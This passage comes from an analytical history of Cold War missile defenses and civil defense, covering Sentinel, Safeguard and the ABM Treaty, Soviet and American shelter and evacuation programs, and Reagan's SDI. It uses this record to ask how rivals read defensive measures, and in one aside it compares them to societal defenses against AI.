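Johnson also consulted past and present science advisers, nearly all of whom opposed a large system. In the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, most of their objections concern the likely Soviet response. Jerome Wiesner, who had worked on air and missile defenses for much of his career, said that countries tend to build more weapons than they need to overcome a defense, so a war would kill more people. Only George Kistiakowsky made the charge about intentions, saying that an ABM system "constitutes preparation for nuclear war". He was an American chemist, so his remark does not show that Soviet officials drew the same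 conclusion.

### Defending missiles instead of cities

McNamara was willing to accept a limited missile defense. The draft Wheeler read from in Austin had rejected deployment for any purpose, but McNamara offered a "thin" system at the meeting as a fallback, and his later draft recommended it. The system would cost about $4 billion and was supposed to stop a Chinese attack, an accidental launch or a small attack meant as blackmail, and to protect some of America's Minuteman missile silos.

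Defending silos followed Schelling's advice to protect weapons rather than people, since it preserves one side's ability to retaliate without weakening the other's. On the worst existing forecast for 1974, about 470 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without a defense and 730 with the thin system. McNamara also considered a worse case, in which the Soviets put six accurate warheads on each of 200 large missiles. Only 90 Minuteman missiles would then survive without a defense, and 280 with it. In Ellsberg's terms, protecting silos raises the Soviet Union's critical risk because it increases the harm the Soviets would suffer if they struck first.

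The thin system would also have protected some cities. In 1974 it would have cut American deaths from 100 million to 85 million if the Soviets struck first, and from 80 million to 65 million if the United States did. Assuming no gain from winning, the American critical risk falls only from 80% to 76%. A defense this weak threatened Soviet retaliation little unless the United States expanded it.

A limited American missile defense could plausibly have grown into a larger one. McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, doubted that even a 25-city defense could stay at that size once other cities demanded protection. McNamara said of missile defense in January 1967 that "once you start you are pregnant". Soviet planners had to prepare years ahead, so they could not safely assume that the United States would stop at the first version.

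China had more reason to worry. McNamara estimated that 75 Chinese missiles could kill 10 million Americans without a defense but only 1 million with the thin system. Wiesner observed that the United States would know where China's first missiles were and could destroy them before launch if it expected an attack. If the thin system then stopped any that survived, China would have almost no means of retaliation. Kistiakowsky warned that China could get around the system with submarine-launched missiles or a dirty bomb exploded offshore, so even a small defense might provoke a weaker rival to build up its forces.

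### What Kosygin objected to

Kosygin gave his fullest known answer in London in February 1967, four months before Glassboro. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record. When the British foreign secretary, George Brown, proposed a halt to ABM development, Kosygin accused the Americans of "obscurantism and misanthropy". He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that if every country perfected its missile defenses, nuclear war would be impossible and people could live in peace.

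Kosygin nevertheless accepted much of McNamara's reasoning. He "fully understood" that defenses on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other. He did not want to build ABM systems, because they were very costly, and he said his government had not made a final decision. But he worried that canceling defenses would simply free money for more missiles. He also said that a country that built defenses without developing its offensive weapons was concerned with defense. Wheeler had made a similar claim for Nike-X, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to stop developing offensive weapons.

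At Glassboro in June, the two governments seemed to misunderstand each other. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that Kosygin called offensive weapons the greater cause of tension and offered to discuss offense and defense together. McNamara and Johnson replied that they wanted to limit both. Two days later, Kosygin still complained that the American proposals covered only defenses, and said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued. According to a Reagan Library document on the history of superpower summits, he accused McNamara of taking a commercial approach to a moral problem.

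In these conversations Kosygin did not say that American defenses would signal a planned attack. He had an obvious reason not to, since his own government was building defenses around Moscow. He was mainly defending the Soviet program, so the exchanges are little evidence of how the Soviet military would have judged a large American one.

### From Sentinel to the ABM Treaty

On 18 September 1967 McNamara told a meeting of editors in San Francisco that a heavy ABM system would only drive the Soviet Union to build more missiles, then announced that the United States would build a thin one. *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) put the cost at $5 billion and reported that nearly three-fourths of the speech concerned the Soviet Union, although the system was officially meant to counter China. Seven weeks earlier, Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow had told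 the president that China usually behaved cautiously and that there was "no reason for panic" (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967).

Congressional pressure helps explain the contradiction. McNamara had warned Johnson in Austin that a decision against deployment would be very hard to defend politically. In *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, Halperin (1972), who took part in the decision as a Pentagon official, attributes it largely to bureaucratic and domestic politics. He also recounts that McNamara said in the speech that the thin system could protect Minuteman silos, wrote soon afterward that it would, and then said he had not decided. A Soviet analyst would have had good reason to be confused about the system's purpose.

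McNamara named the system Sentinel in November. Residents of Boston, Chicago and other cities soon protested against nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but gave priority to defending missile silos. He publicly accepted the charge about intentions, saying that a heavy defense of cities could look like the prelude to an attack on the Soviet deterrent. The army finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and shut it down after a few months in 1976.

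The Soviet Union agreed in the summer of 1968 to discuss limits on missiles and missile defenses, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty. It banned nationwide defenses and allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

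### Why did the Soviet Union change its mind?

Surviving documents suggest several motives but do not establish which mattered most. Kosygin complained about the cost of ABM systems months before Glassboro. In August 1967, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, hinted at a long argument inside the Soviet government, according to a letter from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, published by the National Security Archive. Thompson took Dobrynin to mean that the Soviet military was using technical arguments to resist an agreement. Dobrynin also said that McNamara had been more convincing in private than over lunch at Glassboro, though he may have said so out of politeness.

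The American decision to deploy missile defenses may have helped bring the Soviets to arms talks. In late June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to keep funding the Sentinel missile defense system, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko announced that his government was ready for talks. Supporters took this as proof that Sentinel was a useful bargaining chip. The timing fits, but a superpower rarely reverses its policy that quickly, and Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had already shown interest in a broader agreement.

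That broader agreement had also become more attractive. One plausible reason is that the Soviet Union had many more missiles in service by 1968, so a freeze would no longer leave it far behind. An American broadcast script from that year was titled *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*. The ABM Treaty was accompanied by a second agreement that temporarily froze the number of missile launchers on each side, so Kosygin got the link between offense and defense that he had asked for.

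Soviet leaders may have come to share some of McNamara's views on defense. The ABM Treaty's preamble says that limits on ABM systems would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of war. But the Soviets kept their interceptors around Moscow and continued to spend heavily on air defense and civil defense. They accepted limits on their own missile defenses in exchange for limits on American ones, which they could do without believing that city defenses were wrong in principle.

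### Did each side react to the other?

In San Francisco, McNamara had claimed that nuclear build-ups on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Michael Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) that McNamara included "realistically potential actions" as well as actual ones. Wohlstetter called the claim a "portentous tautology", and it is hard to disprove because almost any new weapon could be a response to something a rival might do.

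The records show the American reaction to Soviet defenses most clearly. McNamara told Johnson that the United States had spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on ways to get its missiles past those defenses. It was also developing missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), partly as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet ABM system. McNamara's staff projected that 1,683 American missiles would carry 6,931 warheads by 1976. In Austin he admitted that "we have over-reacted", since American forces could already do unacceptable damage.

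Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike more attractive, because a missile with one warhead can destroy at most one silo, while a missile with several accurate warheads can threaten several. The Soviet defenses around Moscow encouraged the Americans to develop a technology that put both countries' silos in greater danger once both sides had it.

Other evidence fits McNamara's theory poorly. The Soviet Union sped up its missile program before the United States had decided to deploy any ABM system. It might have been preparing for Nike-X, but it also had far fewer missiles than the United States and strong reason to catch up. American forces had also grown for domestic reasons. In 1962 McNamara had told President Kennedy to estimate the forces the country needed and then "take that requirement and double it".

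Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, argued that American planners had more often underestimated Soviet offensive forces, disputing the idea that they kept exaggerating those forces and then overbuilding in response. For example, according to a memorandum by McNamara, American intelligence expected in November 1965 that 200–250 Soviet SS-11 missiles would be ready by mid-1968, but a year later it expected 320–400.

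American forecasts of Soviet missile defenses, by contrast, were too high. McNamara's staff projected that the Soviet Union would have at least 800 long-range interceptors by 1976, and perhaps more than 3,000. When it signed the ABM Treaty, it had 64 around Moscow. The treaty prevented a larger system later, but the Soviets had already been building more slowly than the Americans expected. Wohlstetter's evidence about offensive missiles therefore does not rule out that the United States overreacted to Soviet missile defenses.

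In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter also complained that people rarely say what an arms race is a race in. The United States kept the same number of land-based long-range missiles from 1967 onward, so it was not racing by that measure, but it was adding warheads quickly. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* summarizes him as denying that countries moving in different directions can be in a race. But they can be reacting to each other even if one adds launchers and the other adds warheads.

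McNamara's critics have a stronger case when they question whether American restraint leads rivals to show restraint. *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) challenges the belief that rivals will stop expanding their nuclear forces if the United States limits its own weapons and missile defenses. Harold Brown, who was defense secretary in the late 1970s and favored arms control, said that the Soviets built up when the Americans did, but also that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) nevertheless describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to Soviet modernization.

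The ABM Treaty tested whether removing a defense also removes the response to it. Once the treaty ruled out a nationwide Soviet missile defense, the United States no longer needed MIRVs to penetrate one. It still put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, because MIRVs also let the same number of missiles cover more targets. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs a few years later.

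## Were shelters and evacuation plans read as preparation for war?

Shelters and evacuation plans protect people without shooting anything down, so they resemble most societal defenses against AI more closely than interceptors do. The Soviet press attacked the American shelter program of 1961 as warmongering, and in the 1970s some Americans feared that Soviet civil defense would embolden Moscow to risk a nuclear war. The American reaction is much better documented, because the United States has declassified its intelligence studies and the minutes of a cabinet-level argument about how to respond. The evidence for the Soviet reaction is mostly officials' public statements.

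### Kennedy's shelters

In 1961, Soviet leaders had good reason to read American shelters as preparation for war. President Kennedy announced his shelter program on 25 July in a televised speech about the crisis over Berlin, where the Soviet Union was trying to force out Western troops. *President Kennedy talks to Americans about the need for bomb shelters* (2010) recounts that he called for finding spaces that could serve as shelters and stocking them with essentials. He also asked for more soldiers and a larger military budget. By early 1962, according to Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields*, he wanted $700 million for civil defense in the next fiscal year and aimed eventually to provide shelter space for 180 million Americans.

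Soviet broadcasters accused the United States of using civil defense to prepare for war. They had said little about the American program before mid-1961, but the CIA's *Soviet Reaction to the US Civil Defense Program* (1962) describes a steady flow of comment from then on, much of it aimed at foreign listeners. Soviet commentators claimed that American "militarists" were getting the public used to the idea that nuclear war was inevitable, that corporations wanted to profit from shelters, and that rich Americans would keep their neighbors out at gunpoint. Soviet officials also insisted that shelters were useless, and the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, called them "coffins and tombs prepared in advance".

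Soviet spokesmen were not candid about shelters, though a government could believe both that shelters would fail and that the people building them were planning a war. Khrushchev's wife told American peace marchers that "we are not building air raid shelters", although the CIA believed that Soviet shelter construction had begun by 1950. Leon Goure, writing at RAND, observed in *The Soviet Civil Defense Program* that Moscow was doing its best both to discredit Kennedy's program and to deny having one of its own. The CIA thought a reason for the denial was that Soviet spokesmen had called American shelters a sign of aggression, so admitting to older Soviet ones would have implied that the Soviet Union had been aggressive first.

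The CIA nevertheless concluded that the Soviets had expressed "definite concern". Apart from the propaganda, it had little evidence. One American official back from the Soviet Union had noticed some apprehension among people there in late 1961. The analysts also reasoned that Moscow would prefer a weak American program, because a strong one would improve Washington's bargaining position and make an American attack somewhat more likely. This reasoning is plausible and matches the charge that defenses weaken retaliation, but it is not evidence of what Soviet leaders said to one another.

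Soviet actions reveal little more. The Soviet government set up a new national civil defense organization in July 1961, the month of Kennedy's speech, but the decision probably owed more to a long Soviet debate about nuclear strategy than to Kennedy. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976) traces the Soviet revival back to 1954, when shelter building resumed in the cities. Compulsory-style public training followed in 1955 and evacuation procedures in 1958. The Americans soon lost interest in civil defense, and Congress gave Kennedy only a fraction of the money he wanted, so Soviet planners never had to deal with a large American shelter system.

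### The American alarm of the 1970s

By the mid-1970s, Americans were the ones worried about the other side's civil defense. The Soviet Union had sped up its civil defense work in the late 1960s and placed it under military command in the early 1970s, while the American program had withered. Goure described Soviet plans to empty the cities within 72 hours of an order. T. K. Jones, an engineer at Boeing, argued that such measures could help the Soviet Union survive a nuclear war and rebuild. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, saw civil defense as one sign that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

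Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator, worried that Soviet leaders might evacuate their cities, destroy most of America's land-based missiles, and then dare the president to retaliate, knowing the Soviet Union would suffer far less than the United States in the exchange that followed. *The Nitze Scenario* describes his belief that Moscow was already using its perceived strength to take risks.

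Most of these critics worried more about coercion than about a surprise attack, which they did not expect. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, summarized their fear that if American cities were unprotected, a president would have to give way in a crisis and allies would stop trusting American promises to defend them.

It took more than civil defense to produce this alarm. In 1965, *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense*, by Brown, Gastil and colleagues, treated the Soviet emphasis on defending the homeland as one trait of a cautious and conservative adversary. Kahn co-wrote the report, so this was hardly a dovish reading. Over the next decade, the biggest change was in the Soviet missile force. By 1983, according to Weinstein, the Soviet Union had about 4,600 warheads accurate enough to threaten hardened targets such as missile silos, against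 about 1,650 American ones. Some Americans came to see Soviet civil defense, which had looked like a habit left over from the Second World War, as part of a plan for a first strike.

Weinstein himself doubted that the Soviet plans would work. Planners expected some 17 million city dwellers to walk 30 miles, carrying two weeks of supplies, and then dig their own shelters. No divided highway connected any two Soviet cities, and many roads became impassable in the spring thaw and the autumn rains. Estimates of shelter capacity were based on half a square meter to one square meter per person. Jones conceded that shelters inside cities would not help much against an attack designed to kill the population.

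### What did American intelligence conclude?

American intelligence agencies took the Soviet civil defense program seriously but did not conclude that it was meant to prepare for starting a war. In November 1976 they finished a six-month survey of the program, their first detailed look since 1970. The CIA reported that the program was larger and better developed than the agencies had thought, but that they had found no major changes since about 1971 and no sign of a crash effort or a target date.

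The agencies disagreed about what the program meant. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered it a prudent hedge against attack by a nuclear-armed enemy and thought it would not make Soviet leaders much more willing to risk nuclear war. The intelligence chiefs of the army, navy and air force thought it was an essential part of a Soviet effort to become able to fight and survive such a war. They expected Moscow to use that ability to put pressure on NATO and the Third World.

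A longer study followed in 1977. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist then on the White House staff, summarized a late draft for Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (Huntington, 1977). He predicted that both "alarmists" and "relaxers" would find support in the study. The most striking figures were estimates of how many Soviet citizens would be killed or injured if the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets.

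| Soviet preparation time | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

A week of preparation would cut deaths by 80% or more, mostly through evacuation, because the shelters had room for only 10 to 20% of the urban population. The shelters could still hold nearly all of the roughly 110,000 officials whom the Soviet government most wanted to protect.

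These estimates are generous to Soviet civil defense. The public version, the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), assumes a single American retaliatory strike that does not deliberately target people. It also assumes that American forces stay at their everyday level of alert while the Soviets spend up to a week emptying their cities, and it counts only casualties in the first month. Even so, it judges that the Soviet Union could not prevent massive damage to its economy.

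The agencies judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident of how much protection they had, and that existing defenses would not embolden them to deliberately run a higher risk of nuclear attack. Huntington reported that the agencies generally agreed on the key points, though the State Department was even less worried. This is the most direct evidence of how one superpower's government interpreted the other's civil defense, and it counts against the alarmist view. But it was an American inference about Soviet thinking, and it covered only deliberate risks, so leaders who felt a little safer might still have misjudged a crisis.

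The program's cost also sounded more alarming than it was. The parts that the CIA could price cost about 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1% of Soviet defense spending. Copying them in the United States would have cost about $2 billion, mainly because American staff would have been paid far more. When officials debated whether to publish the study, the CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) warned that the press might report the $2 billion and 20 million casualty figures without the caveats.

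### Why evacuation is more dangerous than shelters

Shelters are always there, so a rival can infer little from them about what their owner intends this week, but an evacuation happens in a crisis and nobody could miss it. Soviet manuals called for announcing the evacuation order through the mass media during a "special period" of high tension. At a cabinet-level meeting recorded by the Policy Review Committee (1978), the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, estimated that two million people an hour would leave Soviet cities for the first two days, or 96 million in all. Some of those present thought this surprisingly slow for so large a country and doubted that satellites would detect it, but Spurgeon Keeny of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected the Soviets to announce it on the air.

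Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that American forces could reach a high level of alert in 48 hours. The Soviets needed two or three days to move most of their urban population, so American forces could be on alert before the evacuation was complete. That would partly defeat the evacuation's purpose, because more American bombers and submarines would survive a Soviet first strike, and the larger retaliation would kill more people than the CIA's table suggests.

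Soviet leaders would then see American forces preparing for war while their own people were on the roads. Turner said that an American strike in the first 6 to 36 hours might cause slightly more casualties than if nobody had left. Carter's staff estimated that an attack halfway through the evacuation would kill 30 million more people than an attack after it was complete. Killing more Soviet civilians would not have saved American lives, so these figures alone gave Washington no reason to strike early. The danger came from how each government would interpret the other's actions. Few governments would empty their cities unless they planned to attack or expected to be attacked, and an American president would have had only hours or days to decide which.

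Unlike permanent shelters, an evacuation also creates a deadline, because people eventually have to go home. In *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, Huntington sent Brzezinski a staff summary that doubted whether either country could keep its people out of the cities for more than about a month. Schelling worried about this deadline, and the 1977 estimates show roughly how much pressure to attack it could create. Suppose Soviet leaders must soon bring everyone home. If they attack first, while the cities are empty, retaliation kills 5 to 10 million people. If they bring people home and the United States later attacks by surprise, 50 to 70 million die. If the leaders count only these deaths and expect no gain from winning, Ellsberg's rule favors attacking once they see a 7 to 20% chance of that later attack. The real threshold would probably be higher, because a ruined economy and deaths after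 the first month would make attacking less attractive.

In quieter times, though, a rival's reliance on evacuation can be reassuring. The Soviet government could not have evacuated its people before attacking without giving days of warning and losing the advantage of surprise. Strong shelters for everybody would have let it attack with much less notice. Keeny made part of this argument in the 1978 meeting, and Brown agreed that a Soviet evacuation would give useful warning. Large-scale shelters would therefore help a planned surprise attack more than evacuation would, although evacuation would be more likely to turn a tense standoff into a war neither side planned.

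Evacuation was more alarming than shelters, but it also protected people better. If the Soviet Union aimed at people directly, Carter's staff expected 25 to 40% of Americans to survive the immediate effects if they stayed in their usual places, and 50 to 70% if they had evacuated. An attacker can overcome a shelter with a bigger or better-aimed weapon, but people scattered across the countryside are harder to kill efficiently.

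No superpower ever evacuated its cities in a crisis, so the evidence for a possible spiral comes from estimates and from what officials expected to do. Nobody knows whether leaders would have found a way to de-escalate.

### Would matching the Soviet program have been stabilizing?

The U.S. government had begun to reconsider civil defense before Carter took office. *U.S. Civil Defense Policy* (1976), a Defense Department paper, shows that the subject was on the agenda of President Ford's National Security Council for 15 December 1976. Carter's government then ordered a larger review in the National Security Council's *Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–32*, and Huntington led the working group.

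The review offered four policies. The government could treat civil defense as a myth and stop pretending that it worked. It could buy some protection as insurance, whatever the Soviets did. It could aim for "equivalent survivability", meaning roughly equal shares of each country's leaders, population and economy would survive a war. Or it could copy the Soviet program outright.

Huntington favored equivalent survivability. Under existing programs, middle estimates were that 50% of Americans and 85% of Soviet citizens would survive the first effects of a major war in the mid-1980s. Better evacuation planning and protection for the leadership would raise the American figure to 75%, or about 55 million more survivors. Over five years, this would cost $925 million more than continuing existing programs, or about $17 per additional survivor. That is very cheap if the plan works, but the estimate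 assumed about a week of warning and the evacuation of 80% of people in the target areas. It also left out what would happen to the survivors after the first month.

Keeny's agency objected that survivors of a nuclear war might envy the dead. Huntington answered that this was "something for the survivors, not us, to decide". The agency's better objection was that the calculation did not reflect real life. Keeny feared that even a policy described as insurance would raise expectations that the government could not meet. The review also reported that some analysts considered civil defense destabilizing because it gave policymakers the illusion that they could limit the damage from a war. On this view, exaggerated claims for a program could do more harm than the program itself.

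Brzezinski thought matching the Soviets' ability to evacuate would make a crisis safer. If Soviet leaders carried out an orderly evacuation while Americans fled in chaos, the president would negotiate from a weak position. If both countries could evacuate equally well, he argued, each would be less likely to need to, because each would know the other could respond in kind. Keeny replied that evacuation would make no difference in a crisis. Brown disagreed with Keeny, but he was also reluctant to put equivalent survivability in writing.

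Brzezinski's argument is strongest if Soviet leaders would evacuate to gain an advantage, because an American evacuation would cancel much of that advantage and they might not bother. It is weaker if they would evacuate out of fear, because a frightened government would still want its people out of the cities, and an American evacuation in response would confirm its fears. Both countries would then have their populations in the countryside and about a month to settle the dispute.

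The proposed American program might have helped in either case by doing more of the planning in peacetime. Existing plans needed about a year of extra preparation to work fully, so a government that took them seriously would have had to start a conspicuous build-up early in a crisis. The proposed program would have cut that preparation to one or two weeks.

### An attempt to negotiate limits

The Carter administration also tried to interest the Soviets in an agreement to limit civil defense. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the subject in Moscow in March 1977, during talks on strategic arms. *US-Soviet Civil Defense Working Group* (Aaron, 1977) reports that the two sides had no substantive discussion, but the Soviets agreed to consider a joint working group. By June they were waiting for an American agenda, but the American government had still not decided what it wanted from the talks.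 It would also have had to define civil defense, since many of the same preparations help with floods and earthquakes.

In January 1978 the CIA thought that Soviet leaders might hesitate to negotiate because they believed they were ahead. A big American program might change their minds, but the analysts expected them to assume that public opposition would block it. Brzezinski also wanted a program as a bargaining chip. At the August meeting he predicted that the Soviets would probably ignore an immediate invitation to talks, but would respond within a year or two if the United States improved its civil defense. He hoped that a later arms treaty would limit civil defense as the ABM Treaty had limited interceptors.

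Brzezinski said that a Soviet refusal to cut back civil defense would be a sure sign that Moscow was serious about fighting a nuclear war. Brown rejected this, and he was right to be wary. Soviet leaders who remembered the German invasion and worried about China might well have refused to give up civil defense even if they had no wish to fight. Compliance would also have been hard to check, because inspectors can count missile launchers but probably could not have verified that a city had abandoned its evacuation plan.

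The two countries never agreed on any limits. The administration turned instead to a modest program of its own. In August 1978, the National Security Council circulated a draft policy that replaced "equivalent survivability" with "enhanced survivability" and said that the United States did not need a program like the Soviet one. Carter signed Presidential Directive 41 on 29 September. According to a later official account published by the State Department, the directive revived the view that defenses were part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part".

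In practice the directive meant crisis relocation, which Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes as moving people from cities to rural "host" areas when an attack seemed likely. President Reagan kept the policy and promised to double federal spending on civil defense. Supporters saw this as overdue. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) criticized earlier policymakers for regarding the protection of American civilians almost as heresy. But many local governments refused to take part in the planning, and the United States never had a system that could reliably move its urban population.

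### Modest programs and sudden ones

The Soviet government does not seem to have answered the American revival with a civil defense build-up. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) reported a steady pace of work and spending. It found no new civil defense initiatives in response to worsening relations since 1980, although it warned that its recent information was limited. The Soviets may have seen no need to respond to an American program that existed mostly on paper. Turner had predicted in 1978 that even an improved program would have only a mild effect on Soviet perceptions.

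American fears about Soviet intentions look exaggerated in hindsight. In 1986, most U.S. intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders saw civil defense as an advantage over the United States. The State Department's analysts again dissented, saying there was no sign that the Soviets expected more than a marginal benefit. The dissenters were closer to the truth, because Soviet leaders did not see civil defense as an advantage they could exploit and grew more skeptical of it over time. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, they shifted the civil defense organization toward peacetime emergencies.

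*Armageddon Insurance* (Geist 2019), a history based on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, connects the American and Soviet civil defense programs to each country's own cultural preoccupations and blind spots. This helps explain why the programs expanded and declined at different times. The Soviet Union kept building shelters while the American program declined, and the United States returned to civil defense years after the main Soviet expansion.

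For a long time the Soviet civil defense program attracted little attention because it was old and routine. Time's *Russia Shelters on the Other Side* reported that the largest Soviet cities held no air-raid drills in the early 1960s, and that many Western observers in Moscow concluded the country had little or no civil defense. The alarm came in the 1970s, when American analysts looked again. In 1976 they counted at least 50,000 full-time civil defense workers, and a year later they counted about 117,000. The count rose because the agencies had learned more about the program, but a worried reader of successive reports could easily have mistaken better intelligence for a rapid build-up.

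Kennedy's program was more sudden than the Soviet one and came with a military build-up in the middle of a confrontation. Soviet propagandists reacted loudly, but the Soviet Union is not known to have decided to prepare an attack or build more missiles because of it. In response to Soviet civil defense, the United States did no more than commission studies, plan evacuations and argue about the strategic balance. This is fairly good evidence that a rival can tolerate modest passive protection, even when its newspapers denounce it.

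The history of civil defense is much weaker evidence about how rivals would respond to protection that works. Kennedy's shelter program shrank before it could protect most Americans, and the Soviet shelters had room for only a small part of the urban population. Neither government had to decide how to respond to an opponent whose people could survive a nuclear war in large numbers without leaving home.

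## How have rivals responded to missile defenses since 1983?

Three times since 1983, the United States has unsettled its rivals with missile defenses that did not yet work or could stop only a few missiles. President Reagan announced plans for a shield in 1983, President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and President Trump ordered what became Golden Dome in 2025. Soviet, Russian and Chinese officials objected, and Moscow presented several new weapons as its answer. Some predated the defenses they supposedly answered, so the officials' explanations need checking against dates and designs.

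### Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, Reagan proposed intercepting Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) that followed, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, studied lasers, interceptors in orbit and other ways to destroy missiles in flight. The government described SDI as "a research program" in a document held by the Reagan Library (2025). The United States never deployed the defense Reagan had proposed.

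Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to stop them from retaliating after an American first strike. The United States was also modernizing its nuclear forces and about to put missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet targets at very short notice. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet interceptors, which they thought would be unreliable against a full American attack but useful against retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike.

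SDI attracted little attention inside the Soviet government at first. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces the Soviet response through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. The commission that oversaw military industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link any of those meetings to Reagan's plan.

Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, because they saw a chance to get money for their own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programs on missile defenses and space weapons, so that the technology would be ready by 1995 if the country needed a shield. Many of the projects predated SDI. Work on a space-based laser called Skif had begun in 1976, and the government had approved new interceptors for Moscow in 1978. The designers even included the Mir space station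 in the programs. SDI made it easier to ask for funds, but can't have been the original reason for most of this work.

Soviet leaders also looked for ways to defeat an American shield. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, asked for countermeasures to be developed faster. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish burning sooner, giving interceptors less time, and missiles that would spin to spread a laser's heat. They also studied fitting existing missiles with five to ten second stages, which would multiply the targets early in flight. The Soviets also had plans to attack the shield's satellites.

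Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviet Union never deployed the missile countermeasures, because it was keeping them in reserve in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. In 1991 it did deploy an improved anti-satellite weapon, which Russia retired two years later.

Some of Reagan's supporters credit SDI with helping to end the Cold War by convincing Soviet leaders that they could not afford to compete. Podvig found no evidence that the Soviet response put any substantial extra burden on the economy. He concluded that SDI had obstructed arms control, because until Soviet leaders trusted their countermeasures, they refused to cut their missiles without limits on defenses. Supporters can fairly answer that the obstruction was brief. In December 1987, fourteen months after the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating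 intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had not given up SDI.

Supporters also argued that restraint had already failed. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation pointed out that American spending on missile defense research, adjusted for inflation, had fallen from $2.1 billion in 1971 to $100 million in 1976. Meanwhile the Soviet Union modernized its interceptors around Moscow and deployed large numbers of missiles that could threaten American silos. In 1989 Soviet officials admitted that their radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, as Reagan had long complained. This record is good evidence that Moscow would have kept building missiles with or without an American shield. But a shield might still have changed what Moscow did, since Soviet engineers had extra measures ready in case the United States built one.

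### Nitze's criteria

Reagan's government tried to define when a defense would be worth deploying. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, a Reagan arms control adviser who had warned about Soviet civil defense in the 1970s, set three conditions. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), a defense had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin".

To be feasible, a defense had to work. It also had to survive attack, because Time quoted Nitze as saying that fragile defenses would be "tempting targets for a first strike". If two countries had orbiting shields that could destroy each other, whichever country fired first might keep its shield and destroy its enemy's. The third condition applied McNamara's cost-exchange ratio, which required that adding defense cost less than adding enough offense to overcome it.

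The Soviet plans targeted the second and third conditions, with anti-satellite weapons to destroy the shield and cheap missile changes to get past it. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* reports a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2% as much as the shield. Heritage argued that critics underestimated their cost and exaggerated how well they would work. The Soviet files support the claim that many countermeasures were cheap, but nobody tested them against a working shield.

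Nitze's criteria were a sensible guide to whether a defense would waste money or tempt an attacker, but a defense that met them would not necessarily reassure a rival. By McNamara's figures, Nike-X might have met the cost condition, yet he expected the Soviets to respond. A shield that met all three conditions would be the hardest to overcome, so a rival would have the most reason to fear it.

Nitze's answer was to move to defenses gradually and in cooperation with the Soviets, while both sides cut their missiles. American officials struggled to explain how that would work. In a private note from February 1985, included in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called the link between SDI and deep cuts "a difficult point in our own thinking". He wrote that the Soviets were doing all they could to argue that SDI would force them to build more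 missiles.

### Why didn't Gorbachev believe Reagan's offer to share?

Reagan thought he could remove Soviet fears by giving Moscow the same protection. At Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, he offered a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defenses. He told Gorbachev that SDI was not meant to let the United States strike first and block the retaliation. He argued that nobody could use a shield that way without ballistic missiles, and that the shield would protect both countries from cheating or a future madman.

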